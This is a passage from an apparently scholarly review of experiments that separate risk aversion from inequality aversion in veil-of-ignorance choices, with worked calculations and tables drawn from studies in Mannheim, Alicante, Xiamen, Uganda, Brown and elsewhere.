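Every ratio m/y is less than 1, so it shrinks towards zero as the power rises, and the bracket approaches p. Because p is positive and the exponent outside the bracket also approaches zero, the bracket raised to that exponent approaches 1, and C approaches m. An infinitely risk-averse person therefore values each distribution at its lowest income, however unlikely that income is, which is why critics of Rawls equate maximin with infinite risk aversion.

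The four distributions in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's sample table show how cautious a chooser must be to follow maximin. The calculation below assumes that the chooser has no other income or savings. For each coefficient of risk aversion, the second column shows the largest cut in income that a person would risk for an even chance of doubling their income.

| r | Largest cut risked | Distribution 1 | Distribution 2 | Distribution 3 | Distribution 4 | Choice |
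|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | $20,750 | $19,150 | $19,850 | $18,050 | 1 |
| 1 | 50% | $19,720 | $18,890 | $19,470 | $17,960 | 1 |
| 2 | 33% | $18,630 | $18,610 | $19,100 | $17,860 | 3 |
| 3 | 24% | $17,600 | $18,330 | $18,740 | $17,760 | 3 |
| 10 | 7% | $14,180 | $16,260 | $16,850 | $17,090 | 4 |

The choice moves from distribution 1 to distribution 3 when r reaches about 1.35, and to distribution 4, the maximin choice, only when r passes 8. A person with an r of 8 would refuse a gamble with equal chances of doubling their income and losing a tenth of it.

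A floor constraint of $13,000 or $14,000 also selects Distribution 3. A moderately cautious person who follows Harsanyi's reasoning and cares about nobody else would therefore make the same choice as someone who believes in a guaranteed minimum. Moderate caution could explain why experimenters find so much support for floors and so little for maximin, but the matching choices do not show that it does.

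The calculation depends heavily on the assumption about other wealth. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students took home a few dollars for each draw, and anyone who considered that alongside everything else they owned would have had almost no reason to be cautious. The calculation applies to students who thought of the figures as a family's yearly income, as the experimenters asked.

### Choosing a society for a grandchild

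Experiments can make the stakes feel large by asking about imaginary lives. In *Measuring Future Grandparents' Preferences for Equality and Relative Standing*, Johansson-Stenman, Carlsson and Daruvala (2002) had people choose between hypothetical societies for their descendants. On average, participants were fairly averse to inequality and cared strongly about how their income compared with other people's.

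The same three economists then tried to measure the two motives separately by having people choose between lotteries as well as between societies, in *Are People Inequality-Averse, or Just Risk-Averse?* (Carlsson, Daruvala and Johansson-Stenman, 2005). The median coefficient of relative risk aversion was between 2 and 3, which implies choosing distribution 3 in the sample table. Most people would also pay something to live in a more equal society. Women and left-wing voters were more averse than others to both risk and inequality. A veil experiment with Indian students found a median coefficient of about 3 whatever the student's caste, according to a summary on the page for EfD Initiative's *Income Inequality, Reciprocity and Public Goods Provision*.

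Carlsson and colleagues' model separates the motives by giving each its own place in the formula. A person's utility depends on

y × φ^(−γ)

where y is the person's own income, φ is the inequality of the society (the standard deviation of incomes divided by their average), and γ measures how much the person minds it. If γ is 0, inequality makes no difference. If γ is 1, a 1% rise in income just makes up for a 1% rise in inequality. Suppose someone could have £24,000 in a society where φ is 0.3 or £20,000 in one where φ is 0.2. If they like both equally, γ is ln(1.2)/ln(1.5), or about 0.45. They know their own income in both societies, so caution plays no part.

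The model oddly implies that raising a rich person's income above some level may lower total welfare, because everybody else dislikes the added inequality.

Costa-Font and Cowell (2024), in *Specific Egalitarianism?*, used the grandchild method in representative surveys of about 2,000 people in England in each of 2016 and 2017. In one question, respondents chose between society A, where incomes run from £20,000 to £100,000 and average £60,000, and society B, where they run from £30,000 to £70,000 and average £50,000. Respondents did not know where in either society the grandchild would be. Using the model above, with average income in place of y, Costa-Font and Cowell concluded that anyone who prefers B has a γ above 0.36.

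The original problem returns here because the grandchild's income is uncertain, so a respondent might choose B only to protect the grandchild. Suppose every income in the range is equally likely, as Costa-Font and Cowell assume, and the respondent does not care about inequality. With an r of 2, A is worth as much to the respondent as a certain £49,700 and B as much as £47,200, so the respondent picks A. With an r of 3, the values are £44,700 for A and £45,800 for B, so the respondent picks B. The median person in Carlsson and colleagues' study has an r between 2 and 3, close to the point where caution alone would lead someone to choose B. This is consistent with Costa-Font and Cowell's finding that risk attitudes are one of the main predictors of their measure.

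They also asked respondents directly, on a scale from 1 to 10, whether reducing inequality is more important than improving the total. This question involves no lottery. On both kinds of question, the average respondent minded income inequality more than health inequality, although with the grandchild questions the gap was statistically significant only in 2016. Their introduction reports average aversion of about 0.8 for health and between 0.8 and 1.5 for income. The abstract reverses these figures, but the detailed results agree with the introduction.

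Many of the answers about grandchildren were extreme, implying either a very strong dislike of inequality or a strong liking for it, and about one respondent in ten gave contradictory answers to follow-up questions. Averages from such data are an unreliable measure of how much equality people would pay for.

### A private lottery over the same amounts

A cleaner method is to ask each participant for two choices that carry the same personal risk. In one, made behind the veil, the participant divides money between two positions, and a coin toss decides which position is theirs and which goes to another person. In the other, a private lottery, the participant divides the same sum between heads and tails and receives the amount on the side that comes up, while nobody receives the rest. A self-interested person should choose the same division in both, so any difference must come from the presence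 of the other person.

Hannah Hörisch ran this comparison with 167 students at the University of Mannheim in 2005 and reported it in *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?* (Hörisch 2008). One of the two positions started with all 12 units. The participant chose how many to move to the other position, and half of the units moved were lost. Moving nothing left 12 and 0, an average of 6, while moving 8 left each position with 4, which is the maximin choice.

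All 167 students made the private choice. Of these, 131 also chose behind the veil, and the other 36 also chose knowing that they held the pie. The table shows the average number of units moved.

| | Known position | Private lottery | Behind the veil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.61 | 3.07 | 3.48 |
| Men | 0.76 | 2.72 | 2.81 |
| Women | 2.37 | 3.69 | 5.00 |

Students allocated far more to the other position when they might end up in it themselves. They allocated almost as much in a private lottery, with no other person involved, so most of the increase came from caution. Among men, caution accounted for practically all of the increase. Women allocated about 1.3 units more when another person would receive the other share.

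Only 18 of the 131 students chose the equal split behind the veil. Women chose it more often (10 of 40, or 25%) than men (8 of 91, or 9%). In the private lottery, where the even split removes all risk, only 7 of 167 chose it. Hörisch notes that earlier experiments by Johansson-Stenman, Carlsson and others in Sweden and India found that about 20% of people chose in line with the difference principle.

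Fourteen students chose the equal split behind the veil but did not insure themselves fully when alone, so extreme caution cannot explain their choice. Hörisch uses this to answer the claim that maximin requires infinite risk aversion, since a strong enough dislike of inequality has the same effect. A simple calculation supports her argument. Suppose someone is indifferent to risk but would give up b units of expected income to narrow the gap between the two people by one unit. Each unit moved from the richer person to the poorer one lowers the average by 0.25 and the gap by 1.5. Moving it is worthwhile if 1.5 × b exceeds 0.25, so anyone whose b is above one sixth will choose the equal split.

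The difference between men and women is based on data from 40 women, and other studies have had mixed results on it. The published version, *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?* (Schildberg-Hörisch 2010, the same author under a later name), attributes the taste for equality to "many subjects".

Hörisch's data also show how much measured risk aversion depends on the stakes. Students with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 who treated the pie as their only wealth would have moved 7 units in the private lottery. The students actually moved about 3, which corresponds to a coefficient of roughly 0.4. People who are very careful with an imaginary grandchild's livelihood take larger gambles with a few euros, so a coefficient from one kind of experiment does not apply to the other.

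### Different people in each condition

Frignani and Ponti (2011), in *Social vs. risk preferences under the veil of ignorance*, found no sign that the other person mattered. At the University of Alicante, 192 students each made 24 choices among four options, each consisting of a high and a low prize. Of these students, 72 knew who would get the high prize, another 72 chose behind the veil, and 48 faced a private lottery.

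Frignani and Ponti assumed that people score each option as

score = average prize − γ × (half the gap between the prizes)

with the participant's own prize in place of the average when positions were known. This γ measures aversion to risk in the private lottery, aversion to inequality when positions are known, and some mixture of the two behind the veil. It came to 0.316 in the private lottery and 0.347 behind the veil, which were not significantly different. With positions known it was only 0.267, significantly lower than behind the veil. The published version, Frignani and Ponti (2012), in *Risk versus Social Preferences under the Veil of Ignorance*, concludes that risk aversion is enough to explain choices behind the veil.

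The difference between the veil and the lottery is 0.031, with a range of about −0.01 to 0.07 based on the reported standard errors. Even at the top of that range, the other person's presence would account for only a fifth of the average aversion behind the veil.

Students who more often picked the risky option in five extra lottery questions had a lower γ both in the private lottery and behind the veil, as one would expect if caution drove both. The students also answered a question about two secretaries, one of whom earned more because she worked faster. Those who thought the difference in pay unfair had a higher γ behind the veil, but the answer made no significant difference in the private lottery. This is a small sign that some of the Alicante students were thinking about equality. Women were slightly less averse than men behind the veil, the opposite of what Hörisch and Carlsson and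 colleagues found.

### The same person forty times

An average can be zero because nobody cares about the other person or because people care in opposite ways. To find out which, a researcher has to observe each participant many times in both conditions. Heufer and colleagues did this with 92 students at Xiamen University in China.

Each student faced 40 budgets, once behind the veil and once as a private lottery. With x for the low amount, y for the high amount, q for a price and z for the size of the budget, the options were all the combinations in which

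q × x + y = z

and y was at least as large as x. At a price of 3, every unit given to the low position cost the high position three. The price ranged from 1 to 5 and the budget from 50 to 260. A student moved a slider that changed a pie chart and the amounts beside it, and at the end the experimenters paid out one of the 80 decisions at random.

On average, the students gave 30.38 to the low outcome in the private lottery and, behind the veil, 30.26 to the poorer person. From these averages alone, a researcher would conclude, as Frignani and Ponti did, that people behind the veil consider only risk.

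The individual results were quite different. For each student, Heufer and colleagues tested whether the average difference over the 40 pairs was distinguishable from zero. Twenty-four students gave significantly more to the poorer person than they gave themselves as insurance, 17 gave significantly less, and the other 51 showed no clear difference. One student put nearly all the money on the good outcome when alone but divided it almost equally when another person was involved. A second student insured heavily when alone, even at high prices, but chose very unequal divisions behind the veil.

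Chance does not explain groups of this size. If none of the 92 people had such tastes, a test at the usual threshold would wrongly pick out about five of them, but it picked out 41. The students' choices also came close to fitting the pursuit of some consistent goal. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, the median student scored 0.98 in both conditions, while computer-generated random choices averaged 0.80.

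A comparison that made weaker assumptions about the data gave similar results. Heufer and colleagues tested whether each student behaved as if more averse to spread in one setting than in the other over the whole range of budgets. About 33% were more averse behind the veil, 28% were more averse in the private lottery, and 17% behaved alike in both. The remaining 22% showed no clear order between the two settings.

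Equality-preferring, neutral and efficiency-preferring students had much the same attitude to risk. In the private lottery, the amounts they set aside for the low outcome responded to prices and budgets in statistically indistinguishable ways. Knowing how cautious someone is with their own money therefore does not help to predict whether they will pay for equality, an independence that Heufer and colleagues call unexpected in the version published in 2025. The Xiamen evidence compares the same people's choices over identical amounts, so it is a more direct test than Carlsson and colleagues' finding that women and left-wing voters are more averse to both risk and inequality, which might suggest that the two attitudes go together.

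One weakness is that the students made all 40 choices of one kind before the 40 of the other. Someone who became bolder or more tired during the session of about 100 minutes would also show a consistent difference between the two blocks. Heufer and colleagues varied the order and found that it had no effect on average, but averages can hide changes in individual boldness, just as they hid the tastes for equality and efficiency. A second block of private lotteries would have shown how much people's choices drift when nothing else changes.

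### Why the designs disagree

The studies seem to contradict one another, but most of the conflict comes from what each comparison can detect.

| Study | Who made the two choices | Average effect of the other person | Individual differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frignani and Ponti | Different people | Not significant | Not measurable |
| Hörisch, all data pooled | Treated as different people | Not significant (p = 0.203) | Not measurable |
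| Hörisch, matched choices | The same people | More equality (p = 0.037) | 35% more equal, 21% less equal, 44% the same |
| Heufer and colleagues | The same people, 40 times | None | 24 prefer equality, 17 efficiency, 51 unclear |

People differ widely in how much they insure themselves. In Hörisch's private lottery, about a third of the students moved nothing, while a few moved 8 units. This variation makes the small effect of the other person hard to detect by comparing separate groups. When the same student makes both choices, the researcher can subtract one from the other, which removes the student's general level of caution. In Hörisch's data, the difference became significant only when she matched each student's two choices.

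Matching does not help when some people favour equality and others dislike it, because the average difference is then small however precise the measurement. More students moved towards equality than away from it in Mannheim, while in Xiamen the two groups were about the same size. Whether a study finds an average taste for equality therefore depends partly on who takes part.

Comparing the spread of choices in separate groups could in principle also detect opposing tastes. If tastes about equality make some people more cautious behind the veil and others less cautious, choices there should be more spread out than private choices. In Xiamen the effect was tiny, with standard deviations of 26.09 behind the veil and 25.75 in the private lottery. An effect that small would have gone unnoticed in the Alicante experiment, which compared groups of 72 and 48 people, so Frignani and Ponti's result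 is compatible with a population like the one in Xiamen. Their conclusion holds for the average chooser, but how many individuals it describes remains unknown.

Repeating the choices matters as well as matching them. Hörisch's students made each kind of choice only once, so a man who moved 4 units alone and 3 behind the veil may have valued efficiency or may just have been undecided. Among the men, 24% moved more behind the veil and 23% moved less, a split that either indecision or balanced tastes for equality and efficiency would produce.

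### What a veiled choice is made of

Kariv and Zame (2009), in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, prove that two simpler kinds of choice together determine what a person will choose behind the veil, provided the person meets certain conditions. One is a private lottery, and the other is a division between oneself and another person in which everyone's position is known.

The proof replaces each division with a private sum that the person likes just as much. Suppose someone likes getting 9 while another person gets 3 as much as getting 10 while the other gets nothing. Suppose they also like getting 3 while the other gets 9 as much as getting 6 while the other gets nothing. For them, choosing the 9 and 3 division behind the veil is then equivalent to a private lottery with an even chance of 10 or 6. How they feel about that lottery depends only on their attitude to risk.

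The example also shows how both groups in Xiamen could arise. The person just described is glad when the other person does well, so the unequal division behind the veil feels less risky to them than a private lottery with prizes of 9 and 3. They will accept more inequality than their private caution suggests. Someone who resents being behind might regard 3 for themselves and 9 for the other as no better than 2 alone. The unequal division then feels riskier than the private lottery, and they will choose more equality.

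Under the theory, people who keep everything when they know their position should choose behind the veil exactly as they do in a private lottery. People who treat themselves and the other person interchangeably when positions are known should make the same choices behind the veil.

Kariv and Zame tested these predictions with people from the University of California, Los Angeles, and Yale Law School, who made all three kinds of choice on similar budgets. Many selfish participants chose alike in the private lottery and behind the veil, but a substantial number did not. Other participants' choices contradicted the prediction for people who treat both positions interchangeably. Most participants chose nearly consistently within each setting, and their choices ranged from utilitarian to Rawlsian. But Kariv and Zame say no existing theory would justify the combinations of choices people made across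 settings. These were early data, and they concede that one of their tests was too weak to separate selfish participants from the rest.

The theory's key condition is that people evaluate a lottery one outcome at a time. A person could reasonably violate this condition if, for example, they thought a coin toss made an unequal result fair. So someone who keeps all the money when they know their position but is more generous behind the veil is not necessarily confused, although their behaviour does not fit the theory.

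### People who take more risk when it creates inequality

A private lottery removes both the inequality and the other person from a veiled choice. Someone who chooses a large total behind the veil may want the other person to have a chance at more money, without liking unequal results. In *Risk Taking With Social Consequences*, Clist, D'Exelle and Verschoor (2024) kept the other person and varied only whether the results would be unequal.

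In the experiment, 320 people from 20 villages in eastern Uganda each chose one of eight lotteries. The safest paid 7,000 for certain, and the riskiest paid 22,000 or nothing with equal chances, for an average of 11,000. The choice also applied to an anonymous partner. In one version, both people won or both lost. In another, one won whenever the other lost, as happens behind the veil. Each person's own chances were the same in both versions, so any change in the choice had to come from the link between the two people's results.

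Clist and colleagues describe the difference with two weights, α for how much a person minds being behind and β for how much they mind being ahead. When both people win or lose together, the lottery is worth v, its value with no inequality. When one wins and the other loses, it is worth

v − ½ × (α + β) × (high prize − low prize)

because the person is behind half the time and ahead the other half. If α + β is positive, the person takes less risk when results are opposite. If it is negative, the person takes more.

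About two-fifths of the participants took more risk when it would produce unequal results, about a third took less, and a quarter took the same risk in both versions. Experimenters have rarely looked for the first group in veil experiments, because they have usually asked only whether participants dislike inequality or ignore it.

Clist and colleagues do not think that these participants enjoy inequality for its own sake. Where neighbours expect successful people to share, how much two people have between them matters more than which of them has it. The opposite-results version also removes the risk to the pair's total. If someone chooses the riskiest lottery, the pair is certain to get 22,000, whereas in the version where both win or lose together, the pair gets either 44,000 or nothing. Participants who expected to share, or who were glad of the other person's luck, had a good reason to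 choose riskier lotteries in the opposite-results version.

The sizes of the three groups changed little when Clist and colleagues varied the partner or the definition of each type, but individuals were less consistent. Only a slim majority fell into the same group with a partner from their own village as with a stranger from another. About a third would have done so by chance, which suggests a real but unreliable tendency. Women were 16 percentage points less likely than men to ignore the link between the results. They were more likely than men to seek inequality, and also more likely to avoid it.

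The balance between dislike of risk and dislike of inequality seems to differ between countries. Clist and colleagues cite a similar experiment by Friedl and others (2020) in which German participants took less risk on average when it would lead to inequality, and women cut back more than men. Neither pattern appeared among participants in Papua New Guinea.

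## Knowing part of one's own position

In the coin-toss experiments in Mannheim, Alicante and Xiamen, participants knew they had an even chance of getting either share. People who choose real institutions are rarely so ignorant. A twenty-year-old voting on income tax does not know what she will earn at fifty, but her schooling and her parents' income give her some idea. Krieger, Meemann and Traub (2022), in *Inequality, Life Expectancy, and the Intragenerational Redistribution Puzzle*, call the amount of information that choosers lack the "thickness" of the veil. Experimenters have used roughly four degrees of it:

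- **Unknown odds.** The chooser sees the possible incomes but not how likely each one is. This is closest to Rawls's original position.
- **Equal chances.** The chooser knows that they are equally likely to take any person's place, as Harsanyi assumed.
- **A likely place.** The chooser knows that their odds are better or worse than other people's, or can guess this from their own abilities.
- **Full knowledge.** The chooser knows which income is theirs.

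The more people know about their own position, the more closely they can fit their choice to their own interests. If they do not know the odds, they cannot dismiss any position as unlikely. If they have an equal chance of being anyone, they can gamble on avoiding a miserable position that only one person in a hundred will occupy, but they still have no selfish reason to favour one person over another. Someone who will probably be rich has a selfish reason to favour the rich, and a selfish person who knows their exact position need not consider anyone else.

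Traub and colleagues had people rank twelve distributions. Krieger and colleagues report that participants who knew their chances were equal tolerated more inequality than those who did not know their chances, but also wanted a higher minimum.

### From an even chance to a good one

Suppose one of two people will earn 100 and the other 20. A tax takes the same share t of both incomes and splits the proceeds equally, which leaves the richer person with 100 − 40t and the poorer one with 20 + 40t. A chooser who cares only about their own income, has logarithmic utility and expects to be the richer person with probability p will maximize

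p × ln(100 − 40t) + (1 − p) × ln(20 + 40t)

The best tax rate for this chooser is t = 2.5 − 3p, if that lies between 0 and 1. The table compares it with the best rates for someone indifferent to risk and someone more cautious. In the table, r is the coefficient of relative risk aversion.

| Chance of being rich | Indifferent to risk (r = 0) | Logarithmic utility (r = 1) | More cautious (r = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
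| 50% | any rate | 100% | 100% |
| 60% | 0% | 70% | 85% |
| 70% | 0% | 40% | 69% |
| 80% | 0% | 10% | 50% |

Someone with logarithmic utility who gave both people equal weight would choose 100% in every row, so the drop from 100% to 10% is entirely due to self-interest. But the last column shows that a person who will probably be rich may still vote for a substantial tax out of caution, even with no concern for the other person.

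### Stated chances of winning

Krawczyk's *Fairness, Risk Aversion and the Welfare State* reports an experiment much like this example. In Amsterdam in 2007, 184 students each had a chance of between 10% and 90% of winning €30. Krawczyk assigned the chances according to the students' reported height, so that the differences would be arbitrary and seem unjustified. In groups of four with exactly two winners, the students chose how much each winner should pay into a pool that all four would share equally.

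Students with poor chances mostly chose large transfers, and those with good chances chose small ones. In Krawczyk's statistical model, every extra ten percentage points in a student's own chance lowered the desired transfer by about €3.50. Making the other members' chances more unequal without changing the student's own had no significant effect.

Some students with an 80% or 90% chance of winning still chose to share. Krawczyk argues that risk aversion cannot explain this, because sharing at 80% would require a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.72, which he calls exorbitant. His claim seems too strong, since the median coefficient in Carlsson and colleagues' study was above 2, although the Mannheim students were less risk-averse with small sums.

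His better argument uses the students with the worst chances to measure confusion. When transfers don't shrink the pool, someone with a 10% or 20% chance of winning has no reason, selfish or otherwise, to choose less than the largest transfer, yet some did. Students with an 80% or 90% chance departed from their most profitable choice more often than these students, and by larger amounts. The difference was significant when a random draw picked the winners, but not when a quiz did.

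### Guessing one's own rank

Experimenters can also leave people to estimate their own odds. Durante, Putterman and van der Weele (2013), in *Preferences for Redistribution and Perception of Fairness*, studied 336 students at Brown University in groups of 21. The payoffs ranged from $0.11 to $100 and matched the shape of the American income distribution. The students chose a tax rate for each of four ways of assigning the payoffs: a random draw, the average income of the student's home area, a general knowledge quiz, and the computer game Tetris. Before choosing, they predicted how they would rank on the last three.

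Students who expected to finish first or second chose an average tax of 3.3%, and those who expected to be in the bottom three chose 76.4%. Among students who were very confident of their predictions, the averages were 1.6% and 81.9%. Their predictions were too optimistic 49.5% of the time and too pessimistic 30.5% of the time. A veil that hides people's results therefore does not make them impartial if they think they know how well they will do. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's working groups had less basis for predicting their results, since they did not know what the task would be.

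Bernasconi, Longo and Maggian (2023), in *When merit breeds luck (or not)*, compared hidden and known test results among 180 participants in Venice. In each round, two people took a short test, which earned the winner 100 points and the loser 50. Luck then moved 20 or 40 points from one to the other. The two of them and a third person with a fixed income voted on a tax that would narrow the gap. Everyone knew who had been lucky, but in half the sessions the two people did not know who had won the test. The table shows the average tax they voted for.

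| Incomes before tax (test winner, test loser) | Knew they had won | Thought they had won | Knew they had lost | Thought they had lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 70 | 13% | 34% | 81% | 72% |
| 120, 30 | 13% | 47% | 85% | 78% |
| 140, 10 | 17% | 54% | 85% | 82% |
| 60, 90 | 91% | 76% | 12% | 44% |

Hiding the result moved the average vote away from the selfish extreme in all eight comparisons, although two of the differences among people who thought they had lost were not significant. The change was largest among people who thought they were ahead. They also voted for higher taxes when the gap was wider, while people who knew they were ahead hardly did.

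Insurance could account for much of this, since people who are only fairly sure of having won have reason to guard against being wrong. Bernasconi and colleagues attribute it to a dislike of inequality, because the pattern remained after they adjusted for people's beliefs and self-rated attitude to risk. Oddly, among people who thought they had won, the surest voted for taxes about 17 points higher than the rest. This supports their view, because people who wanted insurance would vote for lower taxes the surer they were of having won.

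### After the veil lifts

In seven of the 16 sessions at Brown, students learned their ranks and could revise their taxes. Those in the top ten places then chose an average tax of 20.7%, and the rest averaged 83.1%. Self-interest did not explain every choice, since 31.5% of the students who would have earned most with no tax still chose one. Students who had earlier chosen high taxes as outsiders with no stake also chose higher taxes after learning their ranks. All the students made their choices in the same order, so some may have chosen similar taxes to look consistent.

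Knowing their ranks made the students more selfish but also raised the average tax. A few large payoffs pulled the average income above what most students received, so most of them gained from taxation. Many had also expected higher ranks than they got. The average tax rose by about 13.5 percentage points for the three methods where students had predicted their ranks, but the increase fell to a statistically insignificant 4.5 points once Durante and colleagues accounted for expected and actual ranks.

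Bjerk (2016, *In front of and behind the veil of ignorance*) likewise found that people preferred more extreme levels of redistribution as they became more certain of their income. He concludes that most people wanted redistribution as insurance. A smaller group, mainly those with the least to lose, proposed levels that did not serve their own interests. This group was larger when participants could talk before making their proposals.

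Other experiments have found the same shift towards self-interest. Czarnik (2006), in *An Experiment on Redistributive Behavior*, reports that once their own money was at stake, the vast majority of participants tended to abandon the fairness norm they had judged correct behind the veil. Krieger and colleagues describe an experiment by Kittel and others in which participants became more self-interested after learning their position.

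### When the poor die younger

Information about the positions can change people's choices even if they don't know which one is theirs. Krieger and colleagues wanted to know why many rich countries have made their pension systems less redistributive. Poorer people tend to die younger and so collect pensions for fewer years, which might seem a reason to redistribute more.

In an experiment in Hamburg, 250 people took part in groups of five. Each person saw five pension entitlements and chose a level of redistribution between 0%, where pensions were proportional to contributions, and 100%, where everyone got the same. The group's median choice determined the pensions, and the computer then assigned the positions. In three of the four versions, one member got nothing, to imitate early death.

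| Version | Chance of getting nothing, from the lowest entitlement to the highest | Average redistribution chosen |
|---|---|---|
| No deaths | 0% for all | 70% |
| Equal risk | 20% for all | 68% |
| Poor die younger | 33%, 27%, 20%, 13%, 7% | 54% |
| Poor die younger, with compensation | 33%, 27%, 20%, 13%, 7% | 61% |

When the poor die younger, redistribution moves money to people who are less likely to collect it. In one problem, switching from proportional to equal pensions reduced the group's expected total from 2,499 points to 2,400. The version with compensation added enough points to offset this loss.

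Krieger and colleagues think some participants chose less redistribution because they disliked the loss. Participants who were more concerned about efficiency reduced redistribution more in the version without compensation, which supports this explanation. But people also chose less redistribution when there was compensation, so the researchers suggest an "alienation effect" as well, in which people give less weight to the poor who die early.

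In that problem, someone who cares only about their own pension, and whose utility is the square root of that pension, would choose 100% when the risk is equal, about 35% when the poor die younger, and 100% again when compensation is added. Ordinary self-interest can therefore explain why people chose less redistribution without compensation, but not why they also did so with it.

The evidence for alienation is therefore the difference between 68% and 61%, and it is not strong. The difference is highly significant in a test that treats each person's six choices as independent, but only marginally significant for a typical participant in models that allow for the repeated choices.

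The three researchers published a later version in 2025, which attributes the alienation effect to the loss of efficiency, according to *Life Expectancy, Intragenerational Redistribution, and the Alienation Effect* (Meemann, Rikker and Traub, 2026). Meemann and colleagues registered a follow-up trial in April 2026, with data collection planned for 22 April to 22 June. They planned to assign 120 participants to four versions, varying whether the risk is equal or higher for the poor and whether participants know their position. They predict that redistribution will drop by the same amount with and without the veil.

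The trial is too small to test that prediction well. The researchers planned for 30 people per version, having calculated that 26 would give an 80% chance of detecting the original effect. Comparing the effect with and without a veil takes about 52 per version, even if the effect disappears completely when people know their position.

### What depends on the source of the uncertainty

The finding that people choose less selfishly when they know less about their own position holds up well, whether participants are told the odds, guess their rank or take a test whose results are hidden. It also appears in several countries and among different groups of students. How much redistribution people want behind the veil, and what happens to the poorest once the veil is lifted, depend much more on the experimental procedure.

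People's choices depend partly on whether luck or skill will decide their incomes. In *A glimpse through the veil of ignorance*, Krawczyk reports that transfers were about 20% lower when performance rather than luck decided who won. Students at Brown also chose lower taxes when a quiz or Tetris determined incomes than when a random draw did. Overconfidence may explain part of the gap at Brown, but it is less likely to explain the gap in Krawczyk's Amsterdam experiment, where students knew their odds and their own estimates were close to them. Those students probably thought that quiz winners had a better claim to their money. Once the Brown students knew their ranks, they taxed earned and unearned incomes at similar rates.

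Experiencing inequality may also affect people's preferences. Marginal Revolution's *+1 For the Veil of Ignorance* (2023) quotes the abstract of a study in which 138 people voted on rewards in a simulated society, then played a game of chance that repeatedly changed their status. Behind the veil, they preferred inequality that favoured the top. After the veil lifted, people at the top were content with this arrangement, while people at the bottom wanted more equality.

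The way a group reaches a decision can even reverse the veil's effect on the poorest. In *The role of information in choices over income distributions*, Herne and Suojanen (2004) found that more people followed the difference principle without a veil than behind one. In the version without a veil, they gave every member equal bargaining power and a veto. Someone who knows they will be poorest can use the veto to insist on a better deal, whereas nobody behind a veil yet knows that they will be poorest.

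## Judging as an outsider with nothing at stake

A veil of ignorance hides from people which choice would serve their own interests. Another way to get an impartial decision is to ask someone whose interests it does not affect. Experimenters call such a person a spectator. Spectators divide money among others, and their own pay does not depend on the division. The term "spectator" goes back to Adam Smith, who argued in 1759 that a fair judge of conduct is an impartial spectator who imagines being in the place of the people concerned.

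Veiled stakeholders also differ from spectators in what they know. They decide before learning how things will turn out, whereas Smith's spectator decides afterwards and should know as much as possible about the people involved.

Two impartial choosers can disagree. Suppose two people have done the same job, one has done it better, and there is $6 to share. Someone who has an equal chance of being either worker, dislikes risk and cares only about their own pay will split the money equally, whoever did better. A spectator who thinks better work deserves more pay will give the better worker the larger share. Harsanyi's theory rules out this kind of disagreement because it defines an impartial judge as someone who imagines having an equal chance of being each person.

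### Three kinds of impartial judge

In *Whose impartiality*, Aguiar, Becker and Miller (2013) compared stakeholders behind a veil of ignorance with two kinds of outsider, using 192 students in Germany. An earlier version of the paper (Aguiar, Becker and Miller, 2010) gives the detailed figures.

Each group had three stakeholders with arbitrary starting amounts that averaged 40 units. Over 12 rounds, these amounts varied from 40 each to a split of 0, 20 and 100. The stakeholders knew the three amounts but not which one was theirs. In every round, each stakeholder and a fourth person with no stake proposed how to divide another 180 units (worth €18) among the three positions. The experimenters then carried out one randomly chosen proposal. Since the starting amounts totaled 120, a proposal could always leave each stakeholder with 100.

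The outsiders received a fixed payment for their decision. Some of them, the "involved spectators", also had a low, medium or high starting amount like the stakeholders', and they knew which. The "detached observers" always started with 40.

| Judge | Pay depended on the division | Knew own starting amount | Proposals that left everyone equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veiled stakeholder | Yes | No | 57% |
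| Involved spectator | No | Yes | 54% |
| Detached observer | No | Yes, always 40 | 68% |

A stakeholder behind the veil could expect 100 units on average whatever they proposed, so anyone who disliked risk had a selfish reason to propose an equal division. Stakeholders who described themselves as more willing to take risks proposed more unequal divisions. Aguiar and colleagues conclude that attitudes to risk partly explain why people behind the veil were less egalitarian than detached observers.

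The evidence for this explanation is weaker than it looks. Attitudes to risk had no significant effect on the outsiders' proposals, as one would expect if these attitudes matter only to people with money at stake. But their estimated effect on whether someone departed from equality was about 80% as large for involved spectators as for stakeholders, and about two-thirds as large for detached observers. Each outsider role had only 42 people, compared with 156 stakeholders, so the study may have been too small to detect the effect among outsiders.

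The involved spectators gained nothing from favouring anyone, but still favoured stakeholders whose starting position matched their own. When they departed from equality, they gave these stakeholders between 7 and 20 units more on average than detached observers did. The effect was clearest among spectators with low starting amounts and only marginally significant among the others. Having nothing to gain therefore does not make judges impartial if they identify with one of the parties.

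Outsiders are sometimes less egalitarian than people with a stake, as Traub and colleagues' umpires were when the odds were unknown. Results may differ between experiments because the judges had different decisions to make. In the German experiment the total was fixed and nobody had done anything to deserve more, so a judge had little reason to prefer an unequal division. When distributions differ in their averages, an outsider has a reason to accept some inequality.

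If impartial procedures lead to different results, supporters of the veil need a reason to prefer it. One possible reason is that people find some versions of the original position more compelling than others. Bruner and Lindauer (2020), in *The varieties of impartiality, or, would an egalitarian endorse the veil*, asked people to rank descriptions of the original position as well as distributive principles. They found no robust relationship between the two rankings, so people who favoured egalitarian principles did not reliably favour a particular choice situation. People may not realize which principles a procedure tends to produce, or they may judge procedures on other grounds. Bruner and Lindauer also found evidence that no single situation can play the role that social contract theorists want it to play. The authority of a result obtained behind a veil therefore cannot rest on general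 agreement that the veil is the right choice situation.

### Two workers and a third person

The economist James Konow has argued for using informed outsiders instead of people behind a veil of ignorance. In a study published in 2000, he had undergraduates in Los Angeles divide money between two other people who had earned it by working. The students mostly divided it in proportion to what each person had produced.

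According to Aguiar and colleagues, Konow later found that relevant information brought outsiders closer to agreement and made people with a stake less biased. He counted information as relevant if it significantly changed outsiders' average judgment. A drawback of this definition is that a shared prejudice could make a fact relevant. If outsiders paid people less after learning their ethnicity, ethnicity would count as relevant.

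Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden (2020), in *Cutthroat Capitalism versus Cuddly Socialism*, used the spectator method in a large experiment that other researchers have since adapted. They hired 1,334 people in pairs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. For each task, one worker in the pair provisionally received $6 and the other nothing. The researchers then recruited about 1,000 adults in the United States and 1,000 in Norway as spectators, broadly matching each country's population by age, gender and region. Each spectator saw one pair and could move money from one worker to the other, and the researchers paid the workers accordingly.

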